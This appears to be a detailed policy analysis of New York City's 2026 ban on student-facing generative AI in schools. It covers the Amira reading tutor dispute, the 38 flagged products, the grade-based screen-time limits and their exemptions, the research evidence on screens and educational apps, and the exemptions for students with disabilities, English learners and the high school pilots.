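New York had argued about an AI reading tutor two years earlier. In December 2024 the Department of Education asked the Panel for Educational Policy to approve a $1.9 million contract with EPS Learning, a Maryland company. Its AI tool would tutor struggling readers one-on-one, test their reading and screen them for risk of dyslexia.

The day before the vote, Brad Lander, then the city comptroller and a candidate for mayor, asked the department to withdraw the proposal until it had clearer AI policies. He said in Chalkbeat's *Financial watchdog urges NYC schools to withdraw $1.9 million proposal* (2024) that the tool could shape kindergartners' reading, so "let's make sure we're doing this right." He wanted the department to adopt a citywide policy and evaluate how well such tools worked and how they protected student data before it signed a contract.

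The department's spokesperson, Jenna Lyle, first called Lander's objection a "knee-jerk statement issued without doing even basic research", according to Chalkbeat's *NYC withdraws $1.9 million proposal for AI reading tutor*. Two hours later the department withdrew the contract, and Lyle said it would use the delay to consult the public. Greg Faulkner, who chaired the panel, welcomed the delay and said the city had not clearly shown that the program was effective in the schools already using it.

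EPS Learning had said that 46,000 students in 162 city schools used its tool, and Lyle said schools had used it "for years". Withdrawing the contract did not stop those schools from using it. Lander's office did not answer when Chalkbeat asked whether they should be allowed to continue.

### How Amira reached 222 schools

The EPS tool may have been Amira, but Chalkbeat did not name the product in its report on the withdrawal. The city's proposal described a tool that listens to students read aloud and gives feedback in real time. That closely fits Amira, but other companies sell similar tutors. If the EPS tool was Amira under another company's contract, the number of schools using it grew by more than a third after the city backed away from the purchase.

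Without the EPS contract, principals could ordinarily buy small amounts of software like this directly from a vendor. For larger purchases, they generally had to use a company that already had a citywide contract.

Amira Learning's own material suggests that the program was bought centrally rather than by individual principals. *Amira is available for all K-6 schools in New York City!*, the company's undated welcome page for the city's teachers, refers to an announcement by the department and includes the line "The program is paid for and your students are rostered", meaning that their accounts are already set up. Principals who had bought the program themselves would not need to be told that it was paid for. Chalkbeat also described the 38 products as existing citywide contracts, and the reporter who asked Brady about Amira on 2 September called it one of the "big citywide contracts".

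The most likely explanation is that the department paid for Amira under a separate arrangement and schools then chose whether to use it. If the department made that arrangement before December 2024, schools kept a program they already had. If it did so later, it expanded AI reading tutors before adopting the citywide policy that Lander had asked for, since even the draft guidance did not appear until March 2026.

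An account from Lincoln Restler, a City Council member from Brooklyn, suggests pressure from headquarters. At the NYC Mayor's Office press conference, he said he had received dozens of complaints the year before from parents whose children were "talking into AI programs to learn how to read". He said the parents, teachers and principal at the school all opposed this, but "a small faction within the DOE" pushed for it. He did not name Amira, and the press conference was held to celebrate the new policy.

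New Mexico also adopted Amira without much public scrutiny. Its schools had been using Istation's tests, and the state switched to Amira after Amira Learning bought Istation (Robbins, *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*, 2026). Saraí Ortiz, a policy analyst for the state legislature, said it was unclear how the state had vetted the program or whom it had consulted.

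### Recordings of children's voices

New Mexico made Amira mandatory for kindergarten through second grade in 2025–26. Sally DeRadke, a parent whose child attends school in Albuquerque, has also complained that the program collects biometric data, which is information about a person's body or behaviour that can identify them, such as a fingerprint. She told Robbins that it had collected her child's biometric data for a year "without my knowledge or consent". She wanted the school to test her child's reading, but not with AI.

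Amira needs a recording of a child reading only to work out which words the child said. But software can also derive a voiceprint from a recording and use it to recognise the speaker, so whether the complaint is fair depends largely on what the company keeps and how it uses it.

Jennifer Guy, the superintendent in Los Alamos, wrote to the state's education secretary that families were asking where the recordings were stored, for how long and who had access to them, and that her district could not fully answer. Los Alamos and Santa Fe paused their use of Amira in the summer of 2026. Los Alamos switched to DIBELS, a reading test that a teacher gives in person.

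In August, the Las Cruces school district reported that its students' earlier Amira recordings had been deleted, while parents and board members raised wider doubts about the test's reliability (Willis, 2026, *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment's future*). By September, 35 New Mexico state lawmakers had raised concerns, and the company was disputing them (Willis, 2026, *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers*).

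Parents also feared that the company was using their children's voices to train commercial products. Amira Learning says it never uses student data to train public or third-party AI models. That statement doesn't rule out using the data to train its own models, and a company that makes speech recognition for children needs recordings of children. Those recordings didn't necessarily come from these schools, but a parent could reasonably ask for a more complete answer.

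In New York, privacy was one of the panel members' concerns about the EPS contract. Juanita Scarlett, a consultant for the company, had told Chalkbeat that the AI was "a closed, self-contained network". Her description covers whether data leaves the company's system, but not how long the company keeps it. Barring the program only prevents new recordings. State law requires a privacy agreement from each vendor, so the city should be able to tell parents what Amira Learning agreed to do with the recordings it already has.

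### Whether AI reading tutors work

The best evidence on Amira itself comes from a quasi-experiment in Louisiana. Researchers compared elementary school students who had access to the program with students who did not, and found that Amira raised the DIBELS scores of children in kindergarten through third grade. Schwartz calls the effect small but statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Because students were not assigned at random, schools that had Amira may have differed in other ways, such as how much time they spent on reading.

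Most other research on Amira compares students who used it a lot with students who used it less. This is weaker evidence, because a child who completes more sessions may also be absent less often, enjoy reading more or have a better-organised teacher. Any of these could raise her scores even if the software had no effect.

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because chance decides who gets the program. Schwartz reports one such trial, from 2025, which found that a different product, Dysolve, improved the reading scores of elementary and middle school students. Dysolve gives students with reading disabilities exercises in recognising the sounds within words. The trial is good evidence that an AI program can improve some children's reading, but it doesn't show whether a program that listens to first-graders read stories does the same.

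Two studies in China tested a more conversational tool, an AI chatbot that read books with kindergartners. Children who used it made gains in vocabulary, syntax and language development, but when the researchers compared the chatbot with a parent, the children who read with a parent did better on listening comprehension.

| Evidence | Design | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira in Louisiana | Quasi-experiment | Kindergarten to third grade | Small positive effect |
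| Other research on Amira | Mostly heavier users against lighter users | Varies | Cannot separate the program from differences between students |
| Dysolve | Randomised trial | Elementary and middle school | Positive effect |
| AI reading companions in China | Two studies, with a comparison to parents | Kindergarten | Language gains, but better listening comprehension with a parent |
| Amira in Albuquerque | Yearly scores, no comparison group | First and second grade | Highest scores since at least 2021 |

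Schwartz does not report sample sizes, numerical effect sizes or funders for these studies. The funders matter because Mayor Mamdani said he had seen no study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. The Louisiana and Dysolve studies are exceptions to that statement only if no such company paid for them.

Matt Burns, a professor of special education at the University of Florida, told Schwartz there were "none of the rigorous studies that we would need to be confident". Burns is working on a federally funded project to build AI into a reading curriculum, and he thinks AI may be most useful in helping teachers decide what to teach next. Henry May of the University of Delaware, who led the Dysolve study, said AI programs this sophisticated have existed for only a couple of years, so researchers have had little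 time to test them.

School districts often cite simpler evidence, such as a rise in scores after they bought the program. In Albuquerque, 34% of first-graders and 39% of second-graders were proficient in reading in May 2026, the highest figures since at least 2021. The district had no comparison group, so nobody knows how these students would have done without Amira. The starting point, 2021, was also during the pandemic, when many children had missed a lot of school. The district measured the scores with Amira's own test, in the first year the state required it. If the earlier scores came from Istation, part of the change could reflect the new test.

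Although people in Baltimore County, Maryland, once credited Amira with raising test scores, the county is phasing it out as parents call for less screen time, according to Griffith (2026) in *Baltimore County schools phase out AI reading bot*.

The evidence for Amira is therefore positive but thin. The city has little reason to think that removing the program will do serious harm, but the evidence doesn't show that the program was useless. The effect on children will depend a lot on what replaces it. A teacher with two dozen first-graders can't listen to each of them read every day, and practice with software that helps a little may be better than no practice. If schools use the time for small groups with a teacher or a trained volunteer, children could easily be better off.

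### The list of 38

On 2 September, Mamdani put the total at "more than 38" in his prepared remarks, then at "more than 30" and "close to 40" when he answered questions. The list that officials eventually provided has 38 products, so this report uses that number.

The true number of products with student-facing AI is probably higher. Principals buy some software directly, which a list of citywide contracts could easily miss. Chancellor Samuels also acknowledged that schools might have other AI tools, particularly because companies add AI when they update existing software, as Gould reported in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (2026).

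In December 2025, Haimson complained, among other things, that officials would not tell her working group which AI products schools were using. The department said that non-disclosure agreements with vendors prevented it from naming the products. BetaNYC's *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (2026) points out that the city had meanwhile listed seven of the department's AI tools, with their vendors, in an annual report required by local law. Mamdani promised at the press conference that the specifics "will be sent out", but schools opened without a public list.

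Reporters obtained the list after more than a month of requests. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026), published on 23 October, reported that it included widely used reading and maths curricula, assessment tools and a chatbot that the department had developed itself. The department told Chalkbeat that its restrictions applied to generative features for students, not necessarily to whole products, and that it was working with companies to find out whether they could disable those features. The table, from 商傳媒, gives the outcome for seven of the products as of late October.

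| Product | What it is | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amira | Reading tutor | Barred outright |
| All In Learning | Student assessment tool | Allowed after the company turned off AI grading |
| Magma Math | Maths platform with AI-generated hints | Allowed from 5 October, after the company turned off its AI |
| The department's "teaching assistant" | Chatbot developed with Microsoft and used in six schools | Switched off |
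| Wordly | Translation tool for students learning English | Flagged, though the company says it uses no generative AI |
| Read180 | Reading programme from HMH | Flagged, though HMH says it has no student-facing AI |
| Arriba la Lectura | HMH's Spanish-language reading programme | Flagged, with the same denial from HMH |

Switching off the AI worked well for products that didn't depend on it. Students can still do maths problems without AI-generated hints, and teachers can grade tests themselves. All In Learning stayed in more than 100 city schools by switching off its AI. Magma Math also introduced paper versions of its problems, which could help it with schools trying to keep to the screen limits.

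Amira was the opposite case, and the AIM coalition seems to have understood this before City Hall said so. On the day Brady promised to turn off Amira's AI, the coalition said it was relieved that the city was ending its use of the program, K-12 Dive reported. The two statements conflicted at the time. The coalition may have known more, since advocates had met with officials, or it may have assumed that nothing would be left of Amira without AI. Either way, the city did end its use of Amira. In early September, Amira Learning was still asking the department what the policy meant for its product.

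The disagreement with the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt (HMH) is unresolved. HMH's Into Reading is the most popular of the three reading programmes that the city lets elementary schools choose from. After Brady said the city would turn off the AI in HMH's products, a company spokesperson replied that "there is no student-facing AI in Into Reading".

Both sides could be right about Into Reading if its only AI features are for teachers, because the ban does not cover those and there would be nothing to turn off. But HMH also denies that any of its flagged products have AI for students, a factual dispute that someone could settle by logging in as a student and looking. The risk to a school that uses Into Reading is small either way, since officials have talked about disabling features, not withdrawing the curriculum.

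Wordly has a stronger complaint. The company says its translation tool does not use generative AI, and the policy exempts language tools for students learning English, so Wordly seems to have two grounds for staying. Brady's example of an exempt tool was "Hello", a translation app the department created. The difference may be that "Hello" has passed the city's privacy review, but officials have not given Wordly a reason.

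Several of the companies behind the 38 products told Chalkbeat that they didn't know why the department had flagged them. Haimson, by contrast, warned against trusting what companies say about their own AI and asked the department to check products independently, through a fuller and more transparent process. If the department published its reason for flagging each product, companies could correct the department's mistakes, and parents could see whether it had relied only on what the company said.

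## Limits on tablets and laptops, grade by grade

A school that replaces Amira with AI-free software must still limit students' time on it, because the device limits apply to any program a student uses alone on a screen. New York City Public Schools sets these limits by grade.

| Grades | Individual screen time in class | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2-K to 2 | None | Prohibition |
| 3 to 5 | No more than 30 minutes a day | Recommendation |
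| 6 to 8 | No more than 45 minutes a day | Recommendation |
| 9 to 12 | No figure | General advice |

Officials define "1:1 screen time" as a student's direct interaction with a computer or tablet. They want students in every grade to use devices "sparingly" in class, under a teacher's supervision and for a clear instructional purpose. They set no limit in minutes for high schools.

Only the limit for the youngest students is binding. A second-grade teacher may not hand out tablets for a phonics game, but a third-grade teacher who lets her class play the same game for an hour is only going against a recommendation. Chancellor Samuels confirmed this on the first day of school, telling reporters, "The idea is not to go around and say you're at 31 minutes," according to Chalkbeat's *NYC back to school*. He said the "spirit" of the policy was to move students away from screens when possible.

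The NYC Mayor's Office made the difference harder to see by announcing that students up to second grade would have "restricted" screen time, which sounds milder than the policy page's "No 1:1 screen time."

Middle schools may find the recommendation hard to follow because students usually have a different teacher for each subject. If six teachers each use laptops for only ten minutes, their students reach 60 minutes.

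### What does not count

Officials exclude several uses from the limits:

- assistive technology, which students with disabilities may use for as long as they need
- assessments, such as tests that screen for reading problems or diagnose what a student knows
- learning outside school, such as a remote-instruction day when buildings are closed
- centrally approved instruction, such as e-books, robotics, coding and simulations

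Screens that a teacher operates for a whole class or a small group don't count either. Council Member Lincoln Restler seems to have missed this when he praised the policy at the NYC Mayor's Office press conference on 2 September. He said he didn't put screens in front of his 20-month-old son and didn't want a teacher to do so when the boy started school. The policy would stop a teacher from giving his son a tablet but not from showing the class a cartoon on the interactive board, although the separate handbook for early-childhood programmes may cover that in more detail.

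The exception for simulations could matter a lot to science teachers. Michigan Public's *The school year begins in LA with one big change* (2026) describes Khan, a Los Angeles middle school teacher whose school has a lab but no budget for it. His students use laptops for experiments they could not otherwise do, such as simulating a car crash to study Newton's laws. In New York, a class could spend a whole period on a simulation like that without using any of its 45 minutes, if headquarters had approved the simulation.

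Officials have not explained what "centrally approved" means here. All software must pass the city's privacy review before a student uses it, so if passing that review were enough, every permitted program would be exempt from the limits. Officials presumably mean a shorter list of activities that they consider worth the screen time, but a teacher can't tell from the policy page whether her maths program is on it.

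It is also unclear how far the exceptions apply to the youngest students, since officials list them without naming grades. Chalkbeat reported that required reading and maths tests on computers will continue, so a first-grader may still use a laptop a few times a year. Read literally, the policy would also let her class take an approved coding lesson on tablets. Gould (2026), who saw the rules described in an official presentation the night before the announcement, wrote in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that "most" students up to second grade would not be permitted to use individual devices. That wording allows some exceptions, but not necessarily for a whole class.

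### The tutors on video calls

The ban for younger students was first tested within weeks. The City University of New York (CUNY) Reading Fellows program, which Katie Pace Miles of Brooklyn College created, trains tutors to help struggling readers from kindergarten to second grade. It works in dozens of high-need neighbourhoods, and tutors teach by video call when they can't travel to a school. Last school year, about 30% of the program's 1,600 students were tutored online.

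In September, an Education Department spokesperson said the online tutoring sessions could not continue. Officials publicly reversed that decision in the second week of October, after Chalkbeat asked about it, according to *NYC's classroom device ban already has its first exception* (Zimmerman, 2026). The tutoring usually starts that month.

The refusal followed from the wording of the rule, which covers the device regardless of what the child is doing on it. But officials had said they wanted to protect contact between children and adults, and a video call with a tutor provides that contact. Without the calls, the 480 or so children might have had no tutor at all. Miles said the city had "wisely made an exemption" and that the program had repeatedly improved results for vulnerable readers. She has an obvious interest in the program, but the case for the exemption would hold even if the benefits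 were modest.

### A fourth-grade day with 125 minutes on a laptop

The exceptions greatly affect how much screen time is counted. Suppose a fourth-grade class spends 20 minutes on reading software and 20 minutes on maths practice. Later the students read a centrally approved e-book for 40 minutes and take a 45-minute diagnostic test. The teacher also shows a 10-minute video on the interactive board.

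| Activity | Minutes on the student's own laptop | Minutes that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reading software | 20 | 20 |
| Maths practice | 20 | 20 |
| Approved e-book | 40 | 0 |
| Diagnostic test | 45 | 0 |
| Video on the interactive board | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 125 | 40 |

The class exceeds the recommended 30 minutes by 10 minutes. The teacher could cut each program to 15 minutes, or use the reading software one day and the maths software the next. But each child would still have spent almost two hours on a laptop that day, which might surprise a parent who has heard that the limit is 30 minutes.

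If headquarters had not approved the e-book, the count would rise to 80 minutes, 50 over the limit, even though the children's day would be the same.

Few days include a diagnostic test, so the students use their laptops more than usual on this one. Without the test, they would spend 80 minutes on their laptops and the count would still be 40.

### 150 minutes a week and i-Ready

A limit of 30 minutes a day allows 150 minutes over a five-day week, which is more than the recommended time for i-Ready, one of the best-known classroom programs. The program gives students reading and maths lessons matched to their test results. Its publisher, Curriculum Associates, recommends 30 to 49 minutes per subject per week in *Setting the Record Straight on i-Ready*. A class that used it for both subjects would need 60 to 98 minutes, leaving at least 52 minutes a week for other software.

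The daily pattern also fits. Curriculum Associates' *i-Ready for Families* describes a typical class that splits into three groups and rotates them, so that each group spends about 15 minutes on the program two or three times a week. On a day with both reading and maths, a student would spend about 30 minutes on it.

The invented fourth-grade class uses software much more. With 20 minutes of reading software and 20 minutes of maths practice every day, it would reach 200 minutes a week, 50 more than the city recommends. Each subject would take 100 minutes, about twice the upper end of the range for i-Ready.

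Curriculum Associates puts average use of i-Ready at about 34 minutes per subject per week from kindergarten to fifth grade. The company published that figure to answer critics of screen time, and it isn't specific to New York's schools. If it is roughly right for them, a school that uses i-Ready and little else will have to change little to meet the limit in grades 3 to 5. Schools will have to change more if they put children on laptops to keep them busy while the teacher works with others, or if they use several programs. Sixth-graders in Sheepshead Bay, Brooklyn, told Chalkbeat that their previous schools had often used i-Ready for tests and schoolwork, and other apps for reading.

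The change is bigger up to second grade, because students must stop using i-Ready's lessons on their own devices even if the school used them sparingly. They can still take its diagnostic test, which schools give as many as three times a year and which takes 30 to 60 minutes per subject. A first-grader could spend up to six hours a year on the test and no time on the lessons the company builds from the results. Her teacher could still use the results to plan lessons and group students.

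### Why the allowance starts in third grade

Officials did not say on the policy page why they allow devices starting in third grade. Chalkbeat reports that other districts have chosen the same cutoff partly because state testing begins that year and students increasingly take the tests on computers, including in New York. An eight-year-old who has never scrolled through a passage or typed an answer could lose marks even if she reads well.

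This probably explains the choice of grade, but it doesn't justify daily use. The state test doesn't count towards the limit because it is an assessment. Students need the allowance only to practise, and a few weeks of short sessions might be enough for that. But a child who had no device of her own in second grade now has less than one school year to get used to one before the test.

Students in first grade and below have had no screen time in Los Angeles schools since August, and the other elementary grades were due to get limits in November, Michigan Public reported. New York's cutoff is one grade higher, so a second grader can use a school laptop in Los Angeles but not in New York. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Klein, 2026) reports that Los Angeles has also banned students from choosing their own videos on YouTube and other streaming sites. The screen limits on New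 York's policy page include no similar rule.

### How the limits differ from the phone ban

New York State's ban on phones in schools began in the 2025–26 school year, and Samuels said the new policy did not change it. The city applies the ban to almost any student-owned device that connects to the internet, including smartwatches, tablets and laptops. New York City Public Schools' *Cell Phone and Electronic Device Policy* requires students to store these devices from the first bell to the last, even during lunch and recess.

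The new screen limits apply mainly to school-issued laptops and tablets, which the phone ban does not restrict. Under the two policies together, a second-grader normally can't use either her own tablet or the school's in class. A ninth-grader can't look at his phone in the cafeteria, but neither policy limits how long he can use a school Chromebook.

The two policies also place responsibility on different people. A student who takes out a phone without permission may lose it for the day, and the school may call a conference with the parents or, if the behaviour is disruptive enough, remove the student from class. Schools can't lower a student's grade for using a device or suspend a student for that alone, but repeated refusal to hand one over can lead to suspension. A fourth-grader who spends 50 minutes on a school laptop has normally done what the teacher asked, so the screen limits concern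 how teachers plan lessons. Officials have set no penalty for exceeding the recommended times.

Samuels said at the Mayor's Office press conference that schools had seen "a huge increase in conversations" at recess and in the cafeteria since the phone ban, but he gave no figures. Even if he is right, limits on laptops may not have the same effect, because children were using phones in their free time and use school laptops mainly during lessons.

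### What the paediatricians' statement supports

Among its resources for families, the city lists a policy statement by the American Academy of Pediatrics (2026), an organisation of 67,000 children's doctors. The academy's experts reviewed existing research and made recommendations. They did not run their own experiment, so the statement has no effect size.

The statement does not support a particular number of minutes. Coffey (2026) reports in *New AAP 'Screen Time' Recommendations Focus Less on Screens* that it sets no limit on screen time, unlike the academy's guidance of ten years earlier. Libby Milkovich, who co-wrote the statement, told Coffey that the idea of screen time came from research on television and is hard to apply to the devices children use now. Munzer, Parga-Belinkie and Milkovich (2026) write in the abstract of *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents* that children's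 use of media cannot be understood through "screen limits alone".

The academy was also writing mainly about life outside the classroom, so the city is relying on it for a question that the academy has not yet studied in detail. Its advice on schools includes considering phone policies that give students time to learn without distraction. Milkovich hopes the next report will look more closely at schools, where most students now have their own device.

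The academy's statement does fit the city's reasoning in one respect. The academy asks families to consider what a child's media use crowds out, such as sleep, play or time with other people, and New York officials want to reduce device use that interferes with discussion, hands-on work and sustained attention. Whether a program crowds out anything valuable depends on what the class would otherwise do. Twenty minutes of maths software may be worse than a discussion with the teacher but no worse than twenty minutes of worksheets.

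Curriculum Associates argues that its software is different from entertainment because it has no advertising, autoplay or endless scrolling. The company is defending its own product, but the distinction is fair. The academy mainly objected to platforms whose owners profit from keeping children on them for as long as possible. Curriculum Associates says schools pay according to enrolment, so it earns nothing extra when students spend longer on i-Ready.

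Others who advise schools also put more weight on what children do with a device than on how long they use it. Children and Screens' *Technology and Digital Media in the Classroom* (2025) recommends evaluating programs for quality and effectiveness and choosing those that involve playful learning. The Trump administration has advised schools on both the quality of device use and the amount. Klein reports that Kirsten Baesler, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Education, urged schools to consider a tool's "educational value" as well as how many minutes students spend on it. In May the Office of the Surgeon General recommended that schools limit screen time to improve students' focus, learning and health.

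### Experiments with paper, screens and apps

Research on reading gives the city a better argument for using fewer screens. *Don't Throw Away Your Printed Books* (Delgado, Vargas, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) pooled 54 studies with about 171,000 participants who read on paper or on a screen. Readers understood more on paper, by about 0.21 standard deviations, which would move an average reader from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Paper's advantage was larger when readers had limited time, and it did not appear in studies that used only stories. The studies included adults as well as children, so they are only indirect evidence about a fourth-grade class.

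*A Comparison of Children's Reading on Paper and Screen* (Furenes, Kucirkova and Bus, 2021) pooled 39 studies of 1,812 children aged one to eight. Children understood a story less well on a screen than on paper when the digital book was nearly a copy of the printed one. When the digital version had extra features that helped explain the story, children did better with it than with paper. But talking with an adult about a printed book helped children more than using those features without an adult.

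The city's exceptions don't fit these findings well. The evidence against screens is clearest for plain text that children could read on paper, but approved e-books are exempt from the limits. A fourth-grader can read an approved e-book for 40 minutes without it counting toward her limit, while interactive maths practice, which has no exact equivalent on paper, counts in full.

The evidence on educational apps is more favourable to devices, including in the grades where New York has banned them. *Measures Matter* (Kim, Gilbert, Yu and colleagues, 2021) combined 36 studies of apps for children from preschool to third grade. Children who used the apps scored about 0.31 standard deviations higher in reading and maths than comparison groups, enough to move an average child to about the 62nd percentile. However, the effects were larger on the researchers' own tests than on standardised ones. They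 were also larger for narrow skills such as naming letters than for broader ones such as comprehension, so a higher score may not mean that a child reads much better.

The research on i-Ready mostly compares students who used it with similar students who did not. Evidence for ESSA, a service that rates education research against standards in federal law, describes one such study of over 2,000 students. Those who used i-Ready's lessons scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on the Massachusetts state maths test. The researchers matched the two groups on earlier achievement and demographics, but the groups may still have differed in other ways, as with the Louisiana study of Amira.

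Curriculum Associates also cites a federally funded study by researchers at Georgia State University, who found gains in both subjects among nearly 28,000 students in 131 schools. The company says that matched comparisons are an accepted alternative to randomised trials, which are hard to run in schools. But the trial of Dysolve, the program for students with reading disabilities, shows that randomised trials are possible.

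| Evidence | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delgado and colleagues | 54 studies of readers of various ages | 0.21 in favour of paper |
| Furenes and colleagues | 39 studies of children aged 1 to 8 | Paper better than a plain digital copy, worse than a well-enhanced one |
| Kim and colleagues | 36 studies of apps, preschool to grade 3 | 0.31 in favour of apps |
| i-Ready in Massachusetts | Matched comparison of over 2,000 students | 0.23 in favour of i-Ready in maths |

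These studies don't support a limit of 30 or 45 minutes a day in particular, because they compare paper with screens, or an app with no app. To find the right limit, researchers would have to compare similar classes that used devices for 15, 30 and 60 minutes a day, for example, and see where the benefits stopped growing or the harm began.

The closest thing to a tested amount of screen time is for i-Ready. According to Evidence for ESSA, the Massachusetts results were even stronger for students who averaged 30 minutes a week over at least 18 weeks. This suggests that children can benefit from software in much less time than the city allows in grades 3 to 5. It doesn't show that 40 minutes a day would harm a class, or explain why a sixth-grader should have exactly 15 minutes more than a fifth-grader. The city's limits look like reasonable guesses that are easy to remember, and officials would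 do better to describe them that way.

These studies support a low limit better than they support the complete ban up to second grade, because well-made apps seem to help young children with some basic skills. The best argument for the ban is practical. A teacher of six-year-olds can follow it without timing anyone, and research on shared reading suggests that time with an adult is usually worth more than time with an app, though this supports the ban only if schools give children that time with an adult.

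### Relief, disappointment and sore eyes

Many parents who spoke to Chalkbeat on 10 September, the first day of school, were relieved, and some were thinking as much about home as about school. Julia Jackson, a Brooklyn mother of two sets of twins in fourth and fifth grade, does not let her children have phones or iPads, and they complain that they are the only ones without them. "I really appreciate there's a rule," she said, explaining that she could now point to it.

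Bora Lee, whose younger child is in fourth grade, expected fewer arguments over screens because her children are more likely to accept a limit if she can tell them that school recommends only 30 minutes. She also planned to have them use their Chromebooks in the living room instead of their bedrooms. Neither benefit depends on whether teachers count the minutes. If enough families do the same, the recommendation could reduce screen time at home, where the policy doesn't apply.

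Nickel Douglas, who has a fourth-grader at P.S. 235 in East Flatbush, didn't think AI belonged in the classroom, but she was disappointed by the limits on laptops. Her daughter used to have a laptop from the school. It was easier to carry than her books, and Douglas believed the girl learned more with it. The limits cover time in class, so the school could still lend her daughter one for homework. Sereta Smith, another mother at the school, called herself "old school" and thought children learned better from each other than from screens.

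Yasmina, a sixth-grader in Sheepshead Bay, liked having more books to choose from on a digital platform, but said her eyes "did kind of hurt" and that using devices less might help her focus. Her classmate Zay preferred a printed book because he could feel it in his hands.

Kelly Clancy of Parents for AI Caution thought the limits were too weak. She said in a statement to Klein that children above second grade would have "only easily ignored recommendations" and that the policy would not significantly change conditions in the city's schools. She is right that a school can ignore the recommendation, and Samuels's remark about the 31st minute makes it less likely that anyone will object. But she may be too pessimistic about the effect, because teachers who already wanted to use laptops less now have official support, and principals are supposed to look at how the policy works from day to day.

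Parents will have trouble checking whether the limits are being followed. They can see how long a child has spent on i-Ready by logging in to the child's account, according to Curriculum Associates, but that covers only one program. To find out whether a fourth-grader stayed within 30 minutes for the whole day, a parent would also need the times for every other program and a list of the exempt activities.

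## Who may still use AI: students with disabilities, English learners, high schoolers and staff

Neither the screen limits nor the AI ban applies to assistive technology in a student's legal support plan. For example, a fourth-grader whose plan includes a laptop that she types on with her eyes may use it for the whole school day. The policy also allows some AI use for students learning English, some high school students and staff.

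David Monahan, campaign director at the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said in its *Statement on NYC Public Schools AI Policy* (2026) that there were "too many exceptions to truly protect students from AI harms", but he didn't name the ones he would remove. Other critics have mainly objected to the high school pilots. At the mayor's press conference, Robert Carroll, a State Assembly member who had proposed a similar law, called the exemption for students with disabilities essential.

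### Students with disabilities

An Individualized Education Program (IEP) is a written plan that a federal law, the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, requires for a student who needs special education. A team that includes the student's parents and teachers sets goals and lists the services and equipment the school must provide. The team must also consider whether the student needs assistive technology.

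A 504 plan is named after Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bars schools that receive federal money from discriminating against people with disabilities. Such a plan usually serves students who can follow ordinary lessons with some changes. For example, a student with attention difficulties might get extra time on tests.

New York City Public Schools acknowledges that it must provide the technology these plans specify "regardless of our AI or screen time policies". Mayor Mamdani attributed some of the exemptions to state law. New York State has its own special education rules, but federal law would bind the city even without them.

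When a reporter asked for examples on 2 September, Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, described eye-tracking software for students with severe cerebral palsy or ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. The software uses a camera to work out where on the screen a student is looking, so she can type without her hands. Brady said students write whole papers this way, according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript.

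Her example explains the exemption from the screen limits better than the exemption from the AI ban. Software that estimates where an eye is pointing doesn't generate anything, so the ban wouldn't apply to it. The AI exemption matters if the on-screen keyboard also uses a language model to suggest the rest of a sentence. Typing by eye is slow, so a good suggestion could save the student a lot of effort, but for a classmate who types easily, it would be the kind of shortcut that officials want to remove. An app that describes a diagram aloud to a blind seventh-grader is a clearer case, since it has to generate the description.

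The reporter also asked whether a tool had to be in a student's IEP or whether teachers could use some discretion. Brady said it could be in a 504 plan instead, and that staff who thought another technology would help could discuss it with the school's IEP coordinator. Chancellor Samuels added that students could use assistive technology that helped them communicate with their parents.

The written policy, which officials posted that evening, is broader. It lets students with disabilities keep other accessibility tools that provide support "outside of mandates", such as communication technologies. But officials don't explain who decides whether a student needs one of these tools.

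A sixth-grader with dyslexia might have a 504 plan that gives him extra time but doesn't mention software that reads text aloud. If his teacher followed Brady's answer, she would ask the coordinator before letting him use a version with generative AI. Under the written policy, she could reasonably decide that he needs it and let him use it. The written policy probably governs, but a cautious principal would still want the software in the plan.

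Families have a reason to want that too, because parents who disagree with an IEP team can ask for a formal hearing under federal law. A child still waiting for an evaluation may have no plan, in which case her access depends on the vaguer promise about "necessary" tools.

### Students learning English

For English language learners, Brady gave the example of the department's own Hello App, which translates between students and teachers, and between teachers and parents. A newly arrived seventh-grader could use it to tell her teacher that she doesn't understand the instructions.

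Translation software needs an exemption because it produces new text on request, as a chatbot does. Google researchers tested the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, mainly on translation when they introduced it in 2017. Many translation tools now use large language models, and some read-aloud tools are generative too.

A company's description of its product may not make clear whether the product uses generative AI. Edia's *Improve K-12 math scores, guaranteed*, for example, advertises automated translation and reading aloud in more than 100 languages, but Edia doesn't state there whether either feature is generative. The department and Wordly have disagreed about Wordly's translation tool.

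Tools that do more than translate are harder to judge. A chatbot can translate a science article into Mandarin, rewrite it in simpler English, or answer the questions at the end. The translation lets a student take part in the lesson, but she wouldn't be doing the work herself if the chatbot answered the questions. A simpler version could help a beginner get started but deprive a more advanced student of reading practice.

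Officials allow "necessary tools" without saying which of these uses they consider necessary. The IEP or 504 team decides what assistive technology a student with a disability needs. The policy doesn't say who decides for a student learning English, so the teacher or principal probably does.

Teachers can avoid part of the problem by using AI themselves. They may translate a worksheet with an approved tool, check it and hand it out on paper. But this doesn't help much when a student has a question in the middle of a lesson.

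### The five high school pilots

High school students without either exemption can use generative AI in class if their school joins one of five pilots. The table combines descriptions of the pilots from the NYC Mayor's Office and the school system.

| Tool | Subject | What students do | Time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quill | English | Analyse texts and support claims with evidence | Up to 15 minutes |
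| Edia | Maths | Get step-by-step coaching and explain their reasoning | Up to 20 minutes, never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Chosen by the teacher | Practise with texts or videos that the teacher selects | 20 to 40 minutes |
| Playlab | Several | Use apps made for an assignment and examine AI output for bias and reasoning | 45 minutes, with two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Several | Identify a community problem and develop an AI solution over a semester | One class period |

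The two official accounts give slightly different times for Brisk. The school system lists a total of 20 to 40 minutes a week, but also 10 to 15 minutes once or twice a week, which adds up to only 10 to 30. The mayor's announcement allows 10 to 20 minutes once or twice a week. The school system also calls its figures "examples of expected dosage", while several of them appear as limits in the announcement.

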